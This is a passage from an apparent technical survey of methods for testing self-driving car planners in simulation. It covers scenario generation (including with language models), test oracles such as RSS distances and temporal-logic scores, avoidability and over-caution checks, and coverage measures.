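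Both versions of the cut-in above are also satisfied if the ego vehicle moves right and ends up behind the car, because the two are then in the same lane, although neither has cut in. A tester could exclude this case in Scenic with a monitor, a small program that runs alongside the simulation. The monitor would reject any run in which the ego vehicle leaves its lane before the car enters it. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, monitors are meant for conditions over time that are too complex for a simple `require` line.

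The experiments measured whether RoadLogic could produce the requested traffic and did not test for planner faults. FrenetiX drove every vehicle toward waypoints the solver had chosen. If a planner under test braked early and missed its waypoints, the positions planned for the other vehicles would no longer produce the intended encounter.

### Language models as scenario writers

Some tools use a language model to write the formal description. Gao and colleagues' PlannerForge lets a user ask for a scenario in ordinary English. The language model turns the request into structured settings, such as a city, road types and a mix of vehicles, and conventional software builds the map and traffic from them. The user can then ask for changes, such as an extra truck or a more aggressive driver.

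Gao and colleagues ran 200 requests through the whole process, from generating a scenario to testing a planner on it. With a commercial language model, 4% failed when the tool generated a scenario, 6% of the rest failed when it retrieved one from the database, and 9% of those remaining failed when it made the requested change. In the end, 165 of the 200 survived, or 83%. An open model that the researchers ran themselves got 78% through. The failure rate for changes depended on the type of edit:

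| Requested change | Failures with the commercial model |
|---|---|
| Move the ego vehicle's goal | 0 of 46 |
| Change how a vehicle drives | 3 of 45 |
| Send a vehicle on another route | 6 of 45 |
| Add or remove vehicles | 7 of 45 |

PlannerForge has a language model edit the settings of a traffic simulator, which then calculates how the vehicles move. This works better than having the model write vehicle coordinates directly, as an earlier tool did. For every type of change, at least 94% of PlannerForge's edited scenarios were physically possible, compared with 31% for the earlier tool. A physically possible scenario may still differ from the request. In a separate test of generating scenarios, 92% to 96% of the requested cities, road types and vehicles appeared in the result.

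Txt2Sce starts from written accident reports. Ji and colleagues collected 387 reports on self-driving cars that companies had filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. They removed rear-end collisions, near-duplicates and very simple cases, which left 33 distinct scenarios. A language model read the reports and answered questions about them, and the researchers checked its answers by hand:

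| What the model had to extract | Correct |
|---|---|
| Number of other road users | 96.9% |
| Type of road user | 97.6% |
| Position relative to the self-driving car | 87.8% |
| Sequence of actions | 90.2% |

The most errors were in position and sequence of actions, which matter most for a cut-in. If the two kinds of error were independent, about one description in five would contain at least one of them. The researchers corrected the mistakes before creating OpenSCENARIO XML files. All 33 files then ran, and 31 matched their reports. In the two that didn't match, the other vehicles acted at the wrong time. Because people had corrected the inputs, these figures don't show how well the tool would do unaided.

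The tool then produced 4,373 variations by changing features such as the weather, the vehicles and their actions. It arranged them in a tree, where each new scenario adds one element to its parent. If Autoware handles a cut-in on a clear road but fails after the tool adds a parked van, the van is the likely trigger. Ji and colleagues ran 1,832 of the variations and recorded 1,788 cases of unexpected behavior, including 179 collisions. Nearly two-thirds of the cases were jerky or abrupt driving. The tests ran the whole Autoware system in CARLA, so the totals also include faults outside the planner.

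### When the cut-in never happens

Suppose a tester runs the concrete cut-in, with the car starting 40 meters ahead at 15 m/s. After 2 seconds, the gap is 30 meters. The planner notices the slower car in the next lane and, as a precaution, slows the ego vehicle to 15 m/s. The gap stops shrinking. What happens next depends on how the tester wrote the trigger (the figures ignore the time needed to slow down):

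| When the car changes lanes | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds after the start | It moves over 30 m ahead, at the same speed as the ego vehicle. The planner has almost nothing to do. |
| When the gap reaches 15 m | It never changes lanes. |
| After adjusting its speed until it is 15 m ahead | It slows down, drops back and then cuts in, but no longer drives at a steady 15 m/s. |

A fixed time can also cause unfair collisions. If the planner drives at 24 m/s instead, the ego vehicle is beside the car after 5 seconds, and the script steers the car into it. PlannerForge's scenarios carry a similar risk because the other vehicles follow set trajectories and don't react to the ego vehicle.

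Neurohr and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the original definition of a concrete scenario, which didn't make clear whether the values fix only the starting conditions or the whole sequence of scenes. They distinguish an attribute-level concrete scenario, which sets the starting scene before the run and leaves the vehicles' driving models open, from a trajectory-level one, which describes every movement, as a recording does. In a closed-loop test, a script can only set up the conditions for an event such as "a car cuts in 15 m ahead at 15 m/s", because the planner controls one of the two vehicles.

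A run in which no vehicle cuts in doesn't test how the planner handles a cut-in. If the test checks only for collisions, the run still passes, as would a planner that parked at the start of every test. Scenic avoids this by rejecting any simulation that ends without meeting every `require eventually` condition, as specified in its *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios*. RoadLogic's monitor serves the same purpose for OpenSCENARIO DSL.

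Rejecting runs without a cut-in can make a cautious planner look worse than it is. Suppose a tester gives two planners the same 100 starting scenes. Planner A never slows down early, so all 100 cut-ins happen, and it hits the car cutting in 10 times. Planner B slows down early in 60 runs, which prevents the cut-in, and hits the car in 8 of the other 40. Counting only the runs with a cut-in, A's collision rate is 10% and B's is 20%. Counting every run, A's rate is still 10%, but B's is 8%. The first comparison is misleading because B's early slowing removes many of the easier cases from its results.

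It is therefore worth reporting both rates and the number of runs in which the cut-in never happened. The tester should also check why the planner slowed down, since the cause may be sensible caution or a fault that makes it brake for no reason. To give every planner the same cut-in, the tester can start the simulation later, with the other car already crossing the lane line 15 meters ahead. A planner then gets no credit for slowing down earlier.

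## What counts as a planning failure

An oracle that checks only for collisions can fail a good planner, because some collisions are beyond any planner's control. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a highway with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If one swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go, and it could rule out such situations only by staying off the highway. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo's cars never ran off the road or hit a fixed object, but did have collisions in situations that other drivers had created.

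The collision oracle also passes runs that it shouldn't. A car that never moves passes because it hits nothing, and a car that misses a pedestrian by 10 centimeters gets the same result as one that misses by 10 meters.

Testers can catch the car that never moves by also checking whether it gets stuck. This check needs a time limit, and if the limit is too short, a car sensibly waiting for a gap in heavy traffic will fail. With their three oracles, Kim and colleagues recorded 520 hazardous behaviors in 20,635 tests of Apollo. They grouped these into 156 distinct cases and traced them to 15 root causes, so the number of failed runs is a poor measure of the number of faults.

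The other alternatives are easier to compare on one example, the concrete cut-in from the previous section. The ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s when a car doing 15 m/s moves into its lane 15 meters ahead. Suppose the lane change is instantaneous, and the ego vehicle holds its speed for 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². The gap shrinks by 2.5 meters before the ego vehicle brakes and by another 3.1 meters while it slows to 15 m/s. The gap never falls below about 9.4 meters, so the run passes the collision oracle.

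### A formula for safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, developed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It defines the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically, starting from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

For two cars traveling in the same direction, RSS considers a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes relatively gently. The minimum safe distance is the gap that would still prevent a collision:

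$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a_accel and then brakes at no less than a_min,brake, while the front car brakes at no more than a_max,brake. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

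In the cut-in, if the ego vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it covers 10.4 meters while responding and 57.8 meters while braking. The other car stops in 14.1 meters if it brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is therefore about 54 meters, more than three times the actual gap.

The required distance is long because it allows for the other car braking hard. If the other car had braked at 8 m/s² as soon as it cut in, the ego vehicle would have hit it, even if the ego vehicle had also braked at 8 m/s² after its half-second response time. In this run, the other car kept going at 15 m/s, so gentle braking was enough.

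RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when two cars are too close both along the road and sideways, and the response it requires depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car in the next lane cuts in front of the ego vehicle when the two are already too close along the road, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last. The car cutting in should therefore have stopped moving sideways, and it would be responsible for a collision. An oracle that failed every run with a gap below the RSS distance would fail the ego vehicle for something the other driver did.

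RSS still requires the ego vehicle to compensate for the other driver's mistake if it can do so without causing another accident. In this run, it can do so by continuing to brake until it slows to about 11 m/s, which makes the gap safe again less than 3 seconds after the cut-in. If it hit the other car instead, both cars would have broken the rules. A planner test therefore needs to record separately who created the danger and whether the planner could have avoided the crash.

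Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions can occur if every road user follows the rules. They argue that a car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the required response either restores a safe distance or stops the car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal models of the distance rules, with separate safety theorems for cars moving in the same direction and cars moving toward each other.

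Both the proof and the oracle's verdict depend on the assumed limits, such as how hard the front car can brake. If the ego vehicle can count on braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance for the cut-in falls from 54 to 25 meters. If the tester assumes no limit on the front car's braking, and so treats it as standing still, the distance rises from 54 to 68 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the limits, because strict ones make a car too defensive for normal traffic.

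RSS can also leave nobody clearly responsible for a crash. In one example, a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped vehicle, and the car behind it hits the stopped vehicle. The second driver couldn't see it and was entitled to assume that the first driver would brake in time. The first driver broke the rules but wasn't in the collision.

### Traffic rules that produce a score

Testers can also write rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One common version, signal temporal logic, works with measured quantities such as speeds and distances. It gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. The size of the score shows by how much. For the rule "the gap always stays at least 5 meters", the score comes from the worst moment of the run:

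$$\text{score} = \min_t\,\big(\text{gap}(t) - 5\big)$$

The following table applies the same response (half a second at constant speed, then braking at 4 m/s²) to cut-ins at three distances.

| Distance at the cut-in | Smallest gap | Collision | RSS distance at the cut-in | Score for "always at least 5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 9.4 m | No | Too short | 4.4 |
| 6 m | 0.4 m | No | Too short | −4.6 |
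| 3 m | 0 m | Yes | Too short | −5.0 |

The score flags the near miss at 6 meters, which the collision oracle would pass. A search program can also look for failures by reducing the score step by step. But the near miss and the crash get almost the same score. The score also measures the situation as much as the planner. The ego vehicle did exactly the same thing in the first two runs, and their scores differ by 9 only because the other car cut in 9 meters closer.

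A better rule would be based on how the ego vehicle responds. For example, the tester could require the gap to return to above 5 meters within 4 seconds whenever it falls below that distance. After the cut-in at 6 meters, an ego vehicle that kept braking until it slowed to about 9 m/s would pass, but one that only matched the other car's speed would stay 0.4 meters behind it and fail.

Longer rules are easy to get wrong. For the school buses in Waymo's recall, the rule "if the stop arm is out, the ego vehicle's speed is always zero" would fail a car that was still 100 meters away and slowing down properly. The rule "once the ego vehicle has stopped for the bus, it stays stopped until the arm goes in" would catch the cars that stopped and then drove on, but it would pass a car that never stopped, so the test needs a second rule that requires a stop.

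The usual score for "rule A and rule B" is the lower of the two scores, even if one is in meters and the other in meters per second, so the choice of units can change which failure looks worse. A car that gets 2 meters too close scores −2, and a car that exceeds the speed limit by 1 m/s scores −1, so the first looks worse. If the tester measures speed in km/h, the second car scores −3.6 and looks worse instead. The score also ignores duration, so a gap that is 1 meter too short scores −1 whether it lasts a tenth of a second or a minute.

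### Comparison with an attentive human driver

Another approach is to ask whether a good human driver would have done better. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tests that compare Waymo's system with a simulated driver based on data about real drivers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains a later version of these tests in detail.

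The simulated driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, which makes it better than any real population of drivers. Its response time comes from data on people who were watching the road when a conflict began, and it responds faster when the surprising event unfolds quickly. The program tries three maneuvers for NIEON (braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right) and keeps the one with the best outcome.

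All of the tests concern urgent situations that somebody else has caused, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. Waymo runs its software and NIEON through the same scenarios and counts two things for each:

- **Collisions.** This count leaves out impacts to the rear of the ego vehicle and any that occur while it is stationary.
- **Serious injury events.** These are collisions in which the estimated probability of a serious injury passes a threshold. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

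Waymo groups the scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON on both measures in every group, across all vehicle scenarios combined, and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding bad ones with cyclists. Waymo doesn't require its software to beat NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON has the unfair advantage of always choosing the best of three maneuvers.

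Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the software met all the criteria. About 48% of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. To check that the scenarios could be used to distinguish good driving from bad, Waymo had also varied NIEON's response time and added scenarios to any group in which a slower response didn't significantly change the collision rate.

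Whether a crash counts as a planning failure depends on how good the reference driver is. Kusano and colleagues cite earlier work in which NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk to the responding driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes, which suggests a high standard. But Waymo chooses the response time, and sets a stricter one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. In the 6-meter cut-in, a reference driver who brakes at 4 m/s² must respond within about 0.6 seconds to avoid the other car. A slower reference driver would also crash, so a planner that crashes would have done no worse than the reference.

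Collision counts can be hard to interpret. In one group of scenarios where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, a new version of the software had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. That change also affected when NIEON, the standard of comparison, began to react. Waymo judged the new behavior more cautious and made no further changes, since the group still met the criteria.

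Kusano and colleagues don't publish the counts for each group, so outsiders can't see how narrowly the software passed. The tests also run Waymo's perception software on real or simulated sensor data, so a failure might not come from the planner. A tester could use the same reference driver to test the planner alone. Either way, the two counts don't penalize unnecessary caution. Waymo's tests also exclude the risk of a secondary collision, such as another driver hitting the ego vehicle after it stops.

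### Could the planner have avoided the crash?

A tester can also judge avoidability without a model of a human driver. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) call a collision avoidable if the same planner, with different settings, would not have crashed. They worked with a path planner from an industrial partner. Finding settings that prevent the collision also gives the developer a clue about how to fix the problem.

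One study compared two ways of finding avoidable collisions. The first looks for a collision and then for settings that avoid it, and the second looks for both at once. The second method found more avoidable collisions, and it found some even when the first found none. The first method tended to pick collisions so severe that no settings could prevent them.

This definition has a loophole, because settings that keep the car parked would prevent almost any crash. Less extreme settings might prevent one crash by making the car slow everywhere, or might cause a crash in another scenario. A tester should therefore rerun the whole test suite with the new settings before concluding that they fix the problem. The definition can also miss avoidable crashes. If no settings prevent a crash, the planner may lack a maneuver, such as a lane change, that a better planner would have used to avoid it.

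Several other methods look for evidence that a crash was avoidable. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) reruns the moments before a crash with a changed planner. Wang et al. (2023) pair each collision with a collision-free version of the scenario. *Generating Useful Accident Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, 2022) searches for a "solution" to each generated collision to ensure the scenario is useful for improving the planner.

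Whether a collision counts as a planning failure depends on when the alternative plan begins. In the 3-meter cut-in, an ego vehicle with a half-second response would hit the other car even if it braked at 8 m/s², so braking after the cut-in can't prevent the collision. If the ego vehicle had already slowed to 15 m/s, it would not have hit the other car. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety* reports that an ideal vehicle could avoid more than 90% of the paper's generated accidents by acting 2 seconds before impact. In a sudden cut-in, there may be no sign of danger that early.

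The share of collisions judged avoidable also varies with the driving software. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to generate collisions in the CARLA simulator. By its own measure, 40% of the collisions were avoidable with CARLA's built-in autopilot driving, and 84% with a learned controller in the same set-up. With the autopilot in a second set-up, the figure was 80%. A high percentage may mean that the generator produces fair tests or that the driving software crashes in easy situations. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) instead formally defines when a collision is avoidable, which gives different systems a common standard.

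### Too much caution

A planner can score well on any oracle based on danger by doing too little. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than 10 minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner was at fault, although no official explanation is available.

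It is hard to write an oracle for excessive caution, because stopping is often the right decision. Wan and colleagues limited their tests to situations in which it clearly isn't. Their tool, PlanFuzz, checks rules called planning invariants. Each one names a driving situation, sets conditions on the surrounding objects, and states what the planner should do if they all hold. For lane following, the rule is roughly:

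$$\text{every nearby object is irrelevant} \;\rightarrow\; \text{the planner does not stop}$$

A stationary object is irrelevant if it is completely off the road. A pedestrian is irrelevant if they are off the road and show no sign of moving into the ego vehicle's path. Another vehicle is irrelevant if it is following the ego vehicle or driving somewhere that doesn't conflict with the ego vehicle's route. PlanFuzz adds objects to recorded planner inputs, moves any that break these conditions until they meet them, and runs the planner. The planner has failed if it then stops or abandons a necessary maneuver.

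Wan and colleagues tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware in eight kinds of driving situation. They found nine previously unknown flaws, with at least one in each planner. Seven could make the car stop permanently, another could keep it from reaching its destination in a different way, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. One planner applied a fixed safety margin even to objects outside the lane, so it could treat an empty lane as too narrow to use. The researchers checked the results by hand and found no false alarms.

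The narrow conditions help explain that accuracy, but they also limit what the method can find. Invariants don't cover a planner that waits too long for a pedestrian who might cross, or refuses a gap that most drivers would take. Someone also has to write each invariant from driving norms, which can be disputed. Many people would want a car to slow down for a child playing beside the road, even if the child showed no sign of stepping out.

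### Safe driving by a poor route

A planner can also get the ego vehicle to its destination safely but take an unnecessary detour. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests for this without having to calculate the best path in every scenario. It starts with a run in which a person has confirmed that the ego vehicle took the best path, adds vehicles or traffic cones in places that shouldn't interfere with that path, and runs the scenario again. Since the old path should still be the best one, a very different path suggests a bad decision.

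To compare the paths, Decictor divides the map into 2-meter squares and lists the squares that each path crosses:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{squares on both paths}}{\text{squares on either path}}$$

Decictor flags a run if the similarity between the two paths is 0.6 or less. For example, if each path crosses 50 squares and they share 40, they cross 60 different squares in total, so the similarity is 40/60, or 0.67, and the run passes. With 35 shared squares, the similarity drops to 35/65, or 0.54, and the run fails. Decictor ignores runs that end in a collision or otherwise fail to complete the drive, because existing oracles already catch those.

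Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 with perfect perception data in six starting scenarios, using four-hour runs repeated ten times. Decictor flagged an average of 63.9 cases across the six scenarios. A simpler version that made the same kinds of change at random flagged 35.4, and the best of seven tools designed to find safety failures flagged 17.2. When the researchers replayed the original path in Decictor's altered scenarios, the car could still complete the drive in 97.9% of them.

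A path that still works may no longer be the best one, so the researchers also reviewed the flagged cases themselves. They counted a case only if they all agreed the new path was worse, which left 38.7 of the 63.9. They confirmed every case in lane following, where the best path is usually obvious, but only 1.1 of 5.8 in the scenario with the lowest confirmation rate. Without this review, a developer using Decictor would spend much of the time investigating reasonable decisions.

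The comparison also covers only where the car went. If the added cones slowed Apollo to walking pace along its original path, the two paths would cross the same squares and the run would pass.

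## Measuring how much of driving a test suite covers

An oracle checks one run at a time. Developers also need to know when a planner has passed enough runs, and the simplest measure is distance driven.

### Miles without a fatality

Traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in the US in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than this.

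Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. A car that only matches the human rate could get through a long test by luck. For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that such a car would have just a 5% chance of doing so:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

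A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Fleets are larger now, and at the same pace the 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's November 2026 recall would need a little over three months.

But 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked two harder questions, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes.

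| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate similar to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than humans really is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

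The last row also assumes the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For deaths, such a test would take Waymo's 4,488 vehicles more than 11 years of nonstop driving.

These figures assume that F stays constant throughout the test, but a software update can change it. Under a strict reading, miles driven before an update don't count as evidence about the new version, so the count restarts at zero. Kalra and Paddock expected that verifying changes in performance would take "many millions of miles" each time.

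Discarding all the old miles seems too strict if an update changes only how the planner handles stop signs. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, one participant objected in December 2025 that nobody starts a road test knowing nothing about the car, and treated miles as an addition to the developer's existing confidence. If a developer is 90% sure that an update matches the human fatality rate, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is ten times as dangerous, 27.5 million miles without a death raise the 90% to more than 99%. If the alternative is a version only twice as dangerous, the same miles raise the 90% to 92%.

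The result depends heavily on the starting confidence, as the reply acknowledges. Scenario tests are one way to justify that confidence before the car drives on public roads.

### Too many combinations

Scenario tests can skip the uneventful miles, but there are far too many scenarios to run them all. Suppose a logical scenario for a cut-in has eight parameters, such as the two cars' speeds, the gap, the length of the lane change and the grip of the road. With ten values for each, there are 100 million concrete scenarios. Running them one at a time, at 30 seconds each, would take about 95 years. A thousand simulators working in parallel would take five weeks to test one version of the planner on one kind of cut-in, and a ninth parameter with ten values would increase that to almost a year.

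A system test needs even more parameters, for things like glare, rain and dirt on the lidar. A planner test can leave many of these out, although a perception error model adds some parameters of its own.

*Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the distance a road test would require into a number of scenarios. It then estimates, under certain assumptions, that a developer could simulate about a tenth of them.

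Pairwise testing is a common shortcut that requires every pair of values from different parameters to appear together in at least one run. Two parameters with ten values each have 100 pairs, and each run covers only one of them, so the suite needs at least 100 runs. Because each run covers one pair for every two parameters, a suite with eight such parameters still needs at least 100 runs, which take 50 minutes, and usually somewhat more.

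Those 100 runs are one millionth of the full set. They include at most a tenth of the possible triples, so they will probably miss a planner fault that occurs only at one exact combination of speed, gap and grip. Covering every triple would take at least 1,000 runs, or more than eight hours. Pairwise testing is more likely to find faults that occur across a wider range of values. If the planner fails whenever three particular parameters each take one of their three worst values out of ten, about 2.7% of all scenarios fail, and 100 well-spread runs would probably include one of them. Testing more combinations of the same values will not reveal a fault that occurs only between those values.

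### Predicting the results of tests nobody ran

Pairwise testing reduces the number of runs by ignoring most combinations. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) instead uses completed runs to predict the results of untested combinations. Its method, GUARD, divides the parameter space of a logical scenario into regions where the planner is likely to pass, where it is likely to fail, and where the result is unknown.

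GUARD records how close the ego vehicle came to another road user in each run, and counts 1 meter or more as a pass. It fits a Gaussian process to these distances. This is a statistical model that predicts the distance μ for any untested combination, along with an uncertainty σ that is larger where there are few similar runs. The probability of a pass is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - 1}{\sigma}\right)$$

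where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the model predicts 3 meters with an uncertainty of 1 meter, the probability is 98%. If the uncertainty is 4 meters, the probability is only 69%, so a tester who requires 95% confidence would mark the result as unknown.

GUARD next tests the combination with the highest value of βσ − |μ − 1|, where β is a constant. This favors combinations with uncertain results and those near the boundary between passing and failing. If β is 1, the two examples above score −1 and 2, so GUARD would run the uncertain one.

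Tu and colleagues tested the learned planner PLT in ten logical scenarios with five parameters each, using 1,000 runs per scenario. They defined coverage as the share of the parameter space for which a method predicts a pass or a fail.

| Method | Coverage | Share of failures it predicted | Share of predicted passes that were failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of evenly spaced values | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
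| Pairwise testing | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

Pairwise testing had almost as much coverage as GUARD but predicted fewer than half as many of the failures. To turn pairwise tests into predictions, the researchers had to assume that scenarios sharing a pair of values have the same result, which is often untrue.

GUARD still missed about 41% of the failures. It relies on similar scenarios having similar results, so it would probably struggle with a planner that abruptly switches from braking to overtaking at a certain gap. The researchers also estimated the true results by interpolating between runs on a fine grid, which could hide very small regions of failure.

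### What the measures count

Tu and colleagues' definition of coverage is one of many. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a literature review, notes that many papers never state which definition they use, so the reviewers had to infer it. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are still no standard measures for evaluating generated scenarios. The main definitions differ in what a test suite can leave untested and still get a perfect score.

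| Measure | What it counts | What a perfect score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| ODD categories | Types of road, weather, light and traffic in the tests | Failures in certain combinations of categories |
| Parameter space | The part of a logical scenario with known or predicted results | Wrong predictions, and parameters that nobody included |
| Combinations of values | Pairs or triples of parameter values | Failures that need more conditions at once |
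| Map features | Features of the road network on the test routes | What other road users do there |
| Planner code | Lines or branches of the program that ran | Wrong numbers and missing code |
| Planner weights or parameters | Settings that affected at least one result | Badly chosen settings and missing considerations |

A measure based on the ODD shows whether the tests include the conditions the car is meant for. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) examines this for scenarios collected from driving data. A developer could describe a suite as covering the whole ODD if it includes each item at least once, or only if it includes every combination of items. For an ODD with four kinds of weather, three light conditions, five types of road and six maneuvers, six runs are enough to include each item, but covering every combination takes 360.

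Tang and colleagues describe route coverage, which measures how many features of a map the test routes include. Researchers have used it with Apollo. If a city has 400 intersections but only 12 layouts, a tester can cover every layout without visiting every intersection. However, this measure would count an empty intersection as much as a crowded one.

Code coverage, which Kim and colleagues measured for Apollo's planner in SafePlanner, works well for finding code that no test has run. But suppose a planner brakes when the gap is below 10 meters but should brake below 20. One run with a gap of 5 meters and another with 25 would run both branches without revealing the mistake. Code coverage can't reveal missing code either. CARLA's Behavior Agent looked for obstacles only in its own lane, so a test suite could have run every line of its planner without running a check for vehicles in other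 lanes, because there was none.

### Changing the planner's weights

Many planners choose a trajectory by adding up weighted costs, and they run the same lines of code whichever trajectory they choose. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed counting the weights that scenarios cover rather than lines of code. A scenario covers a weight if changing that weight changes what the planner does.

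For example, suppose a planner can swerve around a parked car or wait behind it. Swerving involves a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s², which the planner multiplies by a weight of 3. Other costs add 1, for a total of 7. Waiting has a total cost of 9, so the planner swerves. If the tester doubles the weight to 6, the total for swerving rises to 13 and the planner waits, so this scenario covers the weight. On a straight, empty road, no sensible option involves much lateral acceleration, so changing the weight would probably have no effect.

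Laurent and colleagues tried this on an industrial partner's planner with six weights. They multiplied one weight at a time by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 or 10, which produced 42 altered planners, and ran each one in ten scenarios. They compared each altered planner with the original in three ways. The table shows how many of the ten scenarios covered each weight.

| The weight penalizes | Path changed | Smallest distance to others changed | Maximum acceleration changed |
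|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral acceleration, in proportion | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Lateral acceleration above a limit | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Speed above a limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration above a limit | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Braking above a limit | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Curvature above a limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The suite covered all six weights by the easiest standard, a change of path, but only four by either of the other two. The speed weight mattered only when two objects crossed closely in front of the car, and only when the researchers removed the weight entirely. Code coverage would not have shown that the suite barely tested the planner's handling of speed limits.

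One scenario, in which a car approaches in another lane, covered no weights. Laurent and colleagues suggest removing scenarios like this because they don't challenge the planner. That makes sense when simulation time is limited, but a later version of the planner might brake for the oncoming car, and only a scenario like this one would reveal it.

Even the weaker results use a lenient measure, since the researchers counted any difference, however small. Covering a weight shows only that it affects the planner's decisions, and its value may still be wrong. If no scenario covers a weight, the suite may be missing a relevant scenario, or the weight may never affect a decision. The study did not test whether suites with higher weight coverage find more faults.

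Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty*, extended the idea to other settings, such as the thresholds in a planner's rules. Because the same simulation can give different results each time it runs, they compared repeated runs statistically before deciding that a setting had made a difference. They tested the method on the Autonomoose driving system and found that it could distinguish between scenarios with manageable overhead. Tang and colleagues point out that such measures are designed for particular planners, so they may not be suitable for comparing different planners.

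### Estimating how many scenario types are missing

The measures so far start from a known list of categories, parameters or settings. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, tried to estimate whether a list of scenario types is complete. They treated this as a coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many stickers someone must buy, one at a time, to fill an album when some stickers are rarer than others.

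Their method has four steps:

1. Sort recorded traffic into scenario types, such as cut-ins and lane changes, and calculate how often each occurs.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, and choose how rare it is.
3. Simulate random draws until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared. Repeat this many times to find how many draws are enough in, for example, 99% of cases.
4. Compare that number with the number of recorded scenarios. If there are more recordings than the simulation requires, a new type that common would probably have appeared already.

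For a fictional highway catalog of 45 types, the results were as follows.

| How common the unseen type is | Scenarios needed for 95% | Scenarios needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,001 | 4,594 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,312 | 46,561 |
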